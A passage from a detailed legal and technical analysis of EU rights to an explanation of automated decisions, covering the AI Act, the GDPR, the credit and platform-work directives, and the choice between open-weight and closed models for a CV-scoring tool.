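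Article 86 applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system, and the rules in Article 6 that make Annex III systems high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An employer could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment tools and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* does not list the right to an explanation among the rules that became enforceable in August, but a law firm's summary is weak evidence on a point it doesn't discuss.

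The employer's argument seems somewhat stronger. If Article 86 already applied, employers would have to give explanations more than a year before vendors had to supply the information needed to write them, and before anyone had to tell applicants about the tool. Still, the literal wording supports the applicant, so a cautious employer would answer requests now. Data-protection law may require this anyway.

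Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers, so it appears to limit Article 86 as well as Article 26. An employer that buys the CV tool in 2026 and never changes it might owe no explanation under the Act even in 2028. The amendment also clarified the scope of this grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

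A tool built on a language model may not keep that protection for long. Vendors regularly rewrite prompts, and providers of closed models retire old versions, forcing vendors to switch. Replacing the model that produces every score looks like a significant change in design, while correcting a typo in the prompt does not. Many changes will fall in between, so an employer should ask its vendor for a record of changes.

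Official guidance is still incomplete. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and in August 2026 Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, advised companies to start evaluating them. The law firm Cobalt says unfinished guidelines and technical standards are the practical reason for the postponement. The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline also lists forthcoming guidance on risk management, quality management and monitoring after a system goes on sale, all of which mainly concerns providers.

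None of that guidance covers how to explain a decision. Dirutigliano and Baldini note that Article 96 doesn't require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 86, and they expect useful decisions from authorities and courts to take several years. BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 86 anyway, and would seek a change in the law if they proved insufficient.

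## Explanation rights in data protection, credit and platform-work law

An employer may already owe a rejected applicant an explanation, although Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has given people a right to information about automated decisions since May 2018. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and BEUC takes this to mean that it doesn't cover cases where the GDPR already requires an explanation. The applicant who scored 41 probably has the GDPR right, because nobody read that CV.

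The GDPR also has heavier penalties. Regulators can fine a company that denies people their GDPR rights up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaches of Article 86.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the CV case, the employer is the controller and the vendor is normally a processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf. Article 28 requires their contract to oblige the vendor to help the employer, as far as possible, respond when people exercise their rights. An employer that needs test scores from a reluctant vendor therefore has a clearer argument under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

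Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

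Where such a decision exists, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same kind of information without being asked.

An employer that lets the tool reject 370 people therefore needs an exception to use it this way at all, which is a bigger problem than writing explanations. Consent is a poor basis, since applicants can hardly refuse. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities accept that automated shortlisting may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. The case for necessity is much weaker with 400 CVs, because a recruiter could read them in a few days.

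### When a score counts as the decision

In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument, made by companies that supply credit scores, that only their customers make decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it had used and how it had weighted them.

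The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, and banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. When a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to provide one.

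In the CV case, the applicant may not need this reasoning. Nobody at the employer opened the CV, so the rejection was fully automated, and the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. SCHUFA matters more if a recruiter glances at every CV and then follows the score. If the employer's records show that recruiters reject almost everyone with a low score, the employer would struggle to deny that the score played the determining role the Court described. If the recruiter actually weighs the score against other factors, Article 22 probably doesn't apply and Article 86 becomes the more useful right.

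SCHUFA was a controller that calculated scores for its own business, while a CV vendor usually acts for the employer. If the vendor reused applicants' scores for other employers, it would probably become a controller too, and applicants could ask it directly for an explanation.

Regulators have also taken a broad view of what a decision is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data-protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) don't rule out that the content an online platform chooses to show someone could count as a decision, especially if it can have serious consequences for that person. A ranking that determines which CVs a recruiter opens seems more likely to count as one.

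### A refused phone contract

Until 2025 it was unclear how much Article 15(1)(h) required a controller to explain. The CJEU settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused the customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her creditworthiness insufficient.

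CK complained to Austria's data-protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this didn't let her understand how her score was produced. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, refused to act because it considered D&B's information sufficient. CK then sued the city.

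The Vienna court asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, D&B would also have to list scores calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

D&B had disclosed to CK a score suggesting very good credit, yet the operator had used an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The Vienna court suspected that D&B had given her false information, and asked the CJEU how much she was entitled to know.

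### What the controller has to explain

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the automated process works and the result it produced for them. The right's main purpose is to let people contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data the process used.

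Sending a complicated formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does describing every step of the process, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court also cited the 2018 guidelines, under which controllers need not disclose the full algorithm. This applies even more strongly to language models. An employer could publish all the weights of an open-weight model and the applicant still wouldn't understand the 41. An attribution graph with hundreds of features would probably fail too, unless someone summarized it in a few clear sentences.

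But the Court added that complexity doesn't release the controller from its duty. An employer can't reply that nobody fully understands how a language model works, even though this is true. It has to say something accurate and understandable about what the tool did with the CV.

The word "actually" rules out explanations that are plausible but inaccurate. The Court held that if D&B's real profiling had differed from the result it gave CK, she was entitled to an explanation of the difference. An employer that copied the CV tool's remark about limited project experience into a letter would be describing a principle the tool hadn't applied.

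A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data, whether or not a decision was automated. The Court confirmed that this includes a profile the company has created, so the applicant can ask for the score. They can also ask for the text the tool extracted from their CV, and if page two is missing, they have found the problem without using an explanation method.

### Trade secrets

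Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't permit this blanket rule. The person's rights must be weighed against the company's interests in each case, and the person must still receive some information.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Read literally, this rule would require companies to go to a regulator whenever they leave something out of an explanation, but in practice the issue will probably arise mainly when someone complains.

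In the CV case, the most likely secret is the wording of the vendor's prompt. If the employer only summarised the prompt and the applicant disputed the summary, an authority or court could compare it with the full text. The employer therefore needs a contract that lets it obtain the prompt and give it to them.

### Is a counterfactual enough?

The Court said that, for profiling like D&B's, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which can be produced by querying the model.

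The passage permits such explanations but doesn't require them. It leaves the assessment to the national court, and the words "inter alia" show that other kinds of explanation may also be sufficient. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses softer wording, describing this information as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

A credit score may come from a formula that an expert can write down, but nobody can do that for a language model. The Court's example still helps employers that use closed models, because it requires only black-box access.

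However, the passage says only that a counterfactual can be clear enough. The controller still has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and a true counterfactual may not do that. Suppose a tool accepts applicants for a laboratory job if they have a required certificate *or* live in a certain district, and it rejects an applicant with neither. The employer could truthfully write that the applicant would have passed with the certificate. The applicant would also have passed if they lived in that district, but they wouldn't learn from the letter that the tool considers where they live.

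A counterfactual also covers only changes to the person's data. It leaves out the prompt, the rubric and the rule that the recruiter opens only the highest-scoring CVs, although the employer has to explain all three as part of the procedure.

Chance can also affect the outcome. Suppose a CV's scores over repeated runs average 71, with a standard deviation of four points, and the cut-off is 72. The CV would then reach the cut-off in roughly four runs out of ten. The random draw was therefore part of the procedure, and a rejection letter that mentioned only missing qualifications would mislead the applicant about why they failed.

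BEUC gives another reason for a fuller explanation. It reads the judgment together with the Court's earlier ruling in *Ligue des droits humains*, where a man could not find out why the authorities had barred him from working at an event. The Court said that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. The certificate letter would fail this test because it would hide the fact most relevant to a discrimination claim.

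A counterfactual is therefore risky on its own, but it can form the core of a good explanation. In the letter about the 41, the employer could give the measured effect of the career gap along with the rubric, the cut-off and any relevant instruction in the prompt. It should also test other factors that might matter, particularly those the applicant has asked about, rather than choose the least embarrassing true statement.

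As with Article 86, the employer needs evidence from the model's internals only for claims about how the model works internally, such as a claim that the model never infers parental leave from an employment gap. Without that evidence, the employer should leave the claim out.

### Credit

Lenders have an additional duty under the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225), which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets the consumer ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

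This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because the assessment only has to *involve* automated processing. The lender must still provide an explanation when a loan officer considers a score alongside other evidence. The directive also avoids the gap that worried the Court in SCHUFA by making the lender responsible for the explanation. A bank that buys scores from an agency therefore needs enough information from the agency to explain them.

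CK might not have benefited from the directive, because its definition of credit generally excludes contracts for continuing services that customers pay for as they receive them. An ordinary phone contract would probably fall outside that definition, so the GDPR is the more useful law in a case like hers.

### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through digital platforms, including the self-employed. Article 11 entitles them to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also provide a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision.

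Platforms must explain their most serious decisions to workers without being asked. If a platform restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses to pay for completed work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

Article 9 of the Platform Work Directive is closer to the CV case. Before a selection procedure starts, the platform must inform candidates about the automated systems it will use, including the main parameters and their relative importance. This requires explaining how the system behaves in general, which a counterfactual for one applicant can't do. With a language model, the platform could estimate each parameter's importance by making the same edits to many past applications and averaging the effects. The right to an explanation in Article 11 belongs to people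 who perform platform work, so a rejected newcomer may have to rely on the GDPR or the AI Act for an explanation of the individual decision.

Member states had to apply their rules under the consumer credit directive from 20 November 2026 and bring the platform-work directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules doesn't affect either directive. Directives normally bind private companies only through national law, so people in a country that missed a deadline may not be able to use the corresponding rights yet.

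### Pending guidance and amendments

The European Commission and the EDPB have been drafting joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that a draft with practical examples of compliance would go to public consultation in the coming months. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, lists AI decision-making among the topics. Pažereckaitė is a legal officer at the EDPB, so employers can reasonably hope for some advice on overlapping explanation rights.

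*A view from Brussels*, a column by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), suggested that the final guidelines might arrive by the end of 2026. Pliauškaitė's review of November's policy news, published in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* on 3 December, doesn't mention them. Employers shouldn't delay their procedures in the hope that the guidelines will appear soon.

Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Act amendments already in force. According to Pažereckaitė and colleagues, under the proposal companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would remove the objection that a recruiter could read the 400 CVs. Automated rejection would be easier to justify, but the change wouldn't by itself abolish the applicant's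 right to an explanation.

The member states appeared reluctant to accept the proposed changes. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text seemed to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft whose preamble again refers to a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. That draft also excluded employment from a proposed relaxation of companies' duty to tell people when they process their data, so employers would still have had to inform applicants of such processing.

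The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The proposal was still in the legislative process in early December, so Article 22 still applies in its current form.

### The four rights compared

An employer, lender or platform may owe explanations under more than one of these laws.

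| Right | Trigger | What the explanation must cover | Who must give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which someone else strongly relies | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data; significance and likely consequences | Controller |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Deployer |
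| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Lender |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A decision that an automated system took or supported | The decision and the reasons for it, in writing for the most serious decisions | Platform |

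## What providers must tell deployers

An employer that has to explain a score of 41 depends on the vendor and the language model's developer for most of the facts. The AI Act requires the developer to give some information to the vendor, and the vendor to give some to the employer. Osborne Clarke reproduces the relevant articles with the July 2026 amendments.

### From the model's developer to the vendor

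Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

Annex XII requires the developer to disclose at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, licence, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input and output sizes, and the technical means of integrating it. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated that data.

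None of the items in Annex XII concerns explaining outputs. A developer could complete the whole list without saying whether its API returns log-probabilities or whether the reasoning text customers see is only a summary. A vendor could argue that the list is a minimum and that vendors need these facts to meet their own transparency duties. That seems a fair reading, but Article 53 also protects the developer's trade secrets, so the vendor may not get everything it asks for.

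The developer keeps a longer file, described in Annex XI, for national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. This file also covers the main design choices, what the developer trained the model to optimise, and any methods it used to detect bias in the data. A vendor of hiring software would probably want to know about those methods, but only the authorities can demand the file.

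The Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A vendor that doesn't receive the required documentation can complain to the AI Office under Article 89.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies such as the vendor. Developers that sign this chapter commit to keeping the form up to date and publishing contact details for requests. They also commit to answering vendors' further questions about capabilities, limitations and integration, normally within 14 days. This commitment may be more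 useful to the vendor than the form, because the form has no heading for explaining individual outputs. Developers that don't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Meta, which develops the Llama models, declined to sign in 2025.

### Open weights and missing documents

Article 53(2) exempts some open models from both sets of documentation. The licence must be free and open-source, and must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use. A model licensed only for research wouldn't qualify, even if anyone could download it.

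The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ counts only those. With 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives these results:

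| Weights | Training operations | Likely position if the licence qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $9 \times 10^{22}$ | Probably not a general-purpose model, so Article 53 doesn't apply |
| 27 billion | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ | Exempt from the documentation duties |
| 400 billion | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Full documentation, because of presumed systemic risk |

The first row reflects the Commission's guidelines, which, as Mayer Brown explains, use $10^{23}$ operations as an indicative threshold for general-purpose models.

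A vendor that chooses the 27-billion-weight model can therefore inspect every activation but may receive no account of the model's known limitations. It could train a probe for parental leave, but it couldn't tell from the weights whether the training data included old hiring decisions. A vendor that buys access to a closed model has the required documents but can't inspect the internals.

Developers of exempt models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Many also voluntarily publish a good deal of documentation. The exemption doesn't cover the vendor, whose CV tool remains a high-risk system even if the vendor releases it free under an open-source licence.

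### What a contract can add

The vendor can also get information through Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or other component. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

For the CV tool, the agreement might guarantee log-probabilities in a fixed output format, access to one exact version of the model for as long as applicants can complain, and several months' notice before the developer retires that version. It might also require the developer to run agreed tests on the model's activations and report the results.

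The vendor may find it hard to insist on those tests, because the agreement only has to cover what is *necessary* for compliance. If the vendor can meet its duties by rescoring edited CVs, the developer can argue that the vendor doesn't need any information about activations. The Act also doesn't specify what happens if a large developer offers a small vendor its standard terms and refuses to negotiate. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which would at least give the vendor a published example to cite.

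Suppliers that make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement. If the vendor uses a free and open-source program written by volunteers to extract text from CVs, the volunteers don't have to assist the vendor, even if the program omits the second page of a CV and lowers the applicant's score.

General-purpose models are excluded from this exception, so their developers need an agreement even when the model is open-source. That fits awkwardly with Article 53(2), which exempts many of the same developers from providing documentation. It is also unclear how the rule works when thousands of companies download a model without contacting its developer. The licence may count as the written agreement, but open-source licences usually promise no support. A vendor that downloads such a model may therefore have a legal right to assistance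 that nobody will provide.

### From the vendor to the employer

The vendor has to prepare two main sets of documents. The first is the technical documentation required by Article 11, which lets authorities assess whether the tool complies with the Act. The vendor must keep it for ten years. Annex IV requires it to cover the tool's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, any third-party model the vendor used, test results, including potentially discriminatory effects, and changes over the tool's lifetime. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

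This file would answer many of the employer's questions, but the Act doesn't entitle the employer to it. The employer receives the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires to be concise, complete, correct and clear. The table shows what some of the required items might look like for the CV tool.

| Required information | Possible entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, and circumstances that affect it | Repeated scores of one CV have a standard deviation of four points; accuracy is lower for CVs in French |
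| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Shortlisting rates by sex and age in the vendor's tests |
| Capabilities relevant to explaining the output, where applicable | The employer can edit a CV and rescore it 30 times; the vendor hasn't tested whether the printed reasons are faithful |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | Scores measure fit with the rubric, not expected performance in the job |
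| Planned changes | The vendor will replace the language model in March |
| How to collect and read the logs, where relevant | Each record contains the extracted text, prompt version, model version and score |

A sensible recruiter who knew the first entry wouldn't treat a 73 as clearly better than a 70. If each CV's score has a standard deviation of four points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4^2+4^2}$, or about 5.7. The scores of two equally good CVs could therefore differ by up to 11 points in 95% of comparisons, through chance alone.

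Applicants may be able to read the instructions too. Vendors must register high-risk systems in an EU database, most of which is public. For hiring tools, the entry must include the electronic instructions for use and briefly describe the system's inputs and operating logic. An applicant who knows which tool the employer used could check whether the vendor warns about CVs like theirs.

### What "where applicable" leaves open

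The words "where applicable" qualify both of the Article 13 items that matter most for explanations. A vendor might therefore argue that because it can't inspect a closed model, its tool has no capability to explain scores and the vendor has nothing to describe.

That argument is wrong because the vendor can explain a score without access to the model's internals. It can edit a CV and measure how the score changes. If it gives employers that function, it has a capability to describe. The closed model doesn't prevent this, so leaving the function out is the vendor's choice.

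It is less clear whether the vendor must build such a function at all. Article 13(1) requires a design transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and it doesn't qualify that duty with "where applicable". But interpreting an output may require less than explaining it. A recruiter who knows what the scale measures, how much scores vary by chance and how the tool performs on similar CVs can interpret a score of 41 without knowing why this applicant got it. Article 13 uses the word "explain" only in the item about existing capabilities, which suggests that its drafters saw a difference.

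Article 13 also ties the required level of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter. These include the employer's duties to follow the instructions and oversee the tool, but the applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter. So a vendor could satisfy the wording of Article 13 and still leave the employer unable to answer an applicant's request for an explanation.

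Article 14 helps somewhat by requiring the vendor to supply the tool in a form that lets the people who oversee it interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The tool must also enable them to override a score and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The vendor can build the necessary measures into the tool or specify measures for the employer to take, and the measures must be proportionate to the risk.

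Printing a fluent reason beside each score could make automation bias worse, because participants in Hong and Roth's experiment became much more confident after reading a model's explanations but hardly any more accurate. To support oversight, the vendor would do better to show the recruiter the range of repeated scores or a random sample of low-scoring CVs.

### Explanation cards

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose are one way to provide this information. Each card accompanies a single explanation and states what the reader can conclude from it. The loan applicant who needed $14,000 in her account is likely to assume that more would also be enough and that the advice will still apply if her other circumstances change. She might also expect similar applicants to get similar advice. The card states whether each assumption holds, and for which values.

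For the second assumption, let $f(x)$ be the score of an applicant with features $x$, and $t$ the score needed for approval. The counterfactual $x_C$ is stable if there are lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$ around it such that

$$f(x) \ge t \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } l < x < u$$

The card gives these limits in plain language. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative in the sense of their earlier paper. The region also has to be large enough to help. If the advice stops applying when the applicant gets a year older, the applicant can at least see that on the card.

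The full example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The applicant has no savings and learns that 100 DM in a savings account would have secured the loan. According to the card, any larger amount would also do, and housing and other loans make no difference. But the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. A new job or another dependant might also change the result.

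A second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP values to check a prediction of heart disease. It plots the values for the 50 most similar patients and adds a band showing how much the prediction moves when a feature such as age changes. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the SHAP values as the effect of getting older.

The doctor in this example is a deployer, and Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help the system's provider comply with Article 13. The cards explain individual outputs, in line with the article's wording on capabilities and interpretation, and make the limits of those explanations clear. A deployer could then use a card to write the explanation it owes to an affected person under Article 86. The provider writes the instructions for use before the system scores any applicant, so the instructions would describe how the system produces cards.

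Cards would be harder to produce for the CV tool. Software can read the exact boundaries of a decision tree, but nobody can list every CV that resembles the applicant's, so the vendor would have to test a sample. If 60 randomly chosen variations within the stated limits all reached the cut-off, the vendor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such variations would fail. This requires only black-box access, but many repeat runs would be needed because the scores vary randomly. Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tables of data and leave it to future studies to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

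### What regulators can demand

An applicant who gets no useful answer can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. This authority can get much more from the vendor than the employer can.

| Who asks | What they can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Instructions for use | None |
| Market surveillance authority | Technical documentation and the data the vendor used for training, validation and testing | Relevant and necessary for its tasks |
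| Market surveillance authority | Source code | Needed to assess compliance, after tests and documents have proved insufficient |
| Equality body or similar authority | Documentation, through the market surveillance authority; technical tests of the tool | Necessary for its mandate; tests only if the documents are insufficient |
| European Commission, including the AI Office | The model developer's documentation; access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code | Access for an evaluation of compliance or systemic risk |

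If the vendor uses a closed model, it can't hand over the model's original training data or weights because it doesn't have them. An authority that can't finish its investigation for this reason can ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must within 30 days supply the information it considers relevant. If the model's developer sells the CV tool itself, the AI Office supervises the tool directly and can order the company to provide access and explanations.

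It is less clear whether regulators can demand a model's weights. The provisions on source code don't mention weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. The Act doesn't define "other technical means", which could cover de facto white-box access. Annex VII explicitly lets notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems, examine a trained model and its parameters when all other reasonable means have failed. That procedure doesn't normally apply to hiring tools, because their vendors assess their own compliance.

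An equality body may be the most useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination. It could ask the market surveillance authority to test the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in a mention of parental leave. The authorities must protect trade secrets, so the applicant might learn the outcome without seeing the prompt or the test data.

### The missing standards

Harmonised European standards are meant to turn these general duties into detailed requirements. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency and human oversight among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations.

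The first standard to be ready, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers quality management, meaning the procedures by which a provider organises its compliance. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A vendor that follows it will have orderly procedures for its documents, but no presumption that its instructions explain enough.

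The transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, and the oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, were both still under development in July 2026 (Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had taken special measures to finish the delayed standards by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The German standards body, DIN, was still inviting comments on the oversight draft until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), which left little time to meet that target.

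The oversight draft will probably be relevant to explanations, judging by its table of contents. DIN lists clauses on helping overseers interpret outputs, training material for overseers, tests for automation bias and the instructions for use. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 13 and 14.

Vendors can consult international standards, including ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 specification on explainability, but following one doesn't by itself create the presumption of compliance. So an employer buying a CV tool now can't rely on a certificate to show that the vendor will provide enough information. Before signing the contract, the employer should ask to see the instructions for use and try using them to explain a few test scores.

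## Choosing between an open-weight and a closed model

The provider of a closed model may withdraw it, so a vendor that can explain a test score when the employer signs the contract may be unable to explain a real score a year later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) discusses withdrawal as one of three problems with closed models. The other two are that outsiders can't separate the model from the system around it and that providers withhold information. The paper is about scientists who want to draw general conclusions about a model. Explaining one rejection is a more modest aim, so the three problems don't all matter equally for the CV tool.

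### A request that arrives after the model has gone

Suppose the tool scores a CV at 41 in January. The provider retires the language model in April, the vendor switches to its successor, and the applicant asks for an explanation in May. The vendor rescores the CV and gets 55, then closes the career gap in the CV and gets 57. Both scores are correct for the new model, but closing the gap would have added about 17 points under the old one, so a letter telling the applicant that the gap hardly mattered would be false.

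Versions of the same model can perform very differently. In a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, cited by Michaelov and colleagues, OpenAI's March 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed in performance from their June successors by as much as 60%. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison, because both versions are no longer available. Michaelov and colleagues also count three versions under the name GPT-4o, and a customer who doesn't specify one gets the current default.

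Vendors can often "pin" a version by requesting a dated release instead of the default. Pinning prevents unnoticed upgrades, but the provider can still retire the version. OpenAI, for example, released a preview of GPT-4.5 through its API in February 2025 and removed it that July. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, while Google's cloud service listed retirement dates usually about a year after release. Providers revise these terms, so a vendor should check the current ones for its exact model. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed provider that guaranteed customers could specify an exact version and keep using it for a reasonable period.

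A notice period is still useful if the vendor acts on it. Before the model disappears, the vendor could test five standard edits to each of the 370 rejected applicants' CVs, such as closing a gap or adding a qualification. Including the unedited CV, with 30 runs per version, this would take 370 × 6 × 30 = 66,600 queries, or about 18.5 hours at one query per second. The vendor could then answer most requests from stored results, but not a request in May about something it hadn't tested, such as an entry about military service.

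With an open-weight model, the vendor can keep a copy of the weights and run new tests whenever a request arrives. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording when and where the copy was obtained, because developers can also update or withdraw open-weight models. The vendor should save its software and settings too, since the same weights can give slightly different results on other hardware or in compressed form.

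Providers of closed models could offer something similar. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Customers can't use those copies, but a contract could require a provider to rescore a disputed CV on a retired model.

### The model and the system around it

A closed API may add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt, filter the answer, or pick tokens by an undisclosed method. Michaelov and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, because customers can't tell which part of the system caused an output. Even APIs that let customers adjust how the model picks tokens don't offer fully deterministic output.

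Suppose a CV mentions a year of cancer treatment, the provider's filter blocks the language model's answer, and the vendor's software records the missing score as zero. When the vendor deletes the line about the treatment, the score rises to 68. The CV would indeed have scored 68 without that line, but the model did not penalise the illness, because its answer never reached the vendor.

This problem has little effect on an explanation of the applicant's result, because the vendor tested the same whole system that scored the CV. It is more serious for the vendor, who has to find and fix the fault. With an open-weight model on its own machines, the vendor could run the model alone, then add the other components one at a time and see where the score changed.

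### Information the provider withholds

Closed providers often hide the full reasoning text, and some no longer return log-probabilities. APIs that still do usually return them only for the most likely tokens. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both several years old, that gives the full distribution or the probability of any token the customer chooses.

The full distribution would tell an applicant how much chance contributed to the result. If each possible score is a single token and the cut-off is 72, the probability of passing is

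$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=72}^{100} p(k)$$

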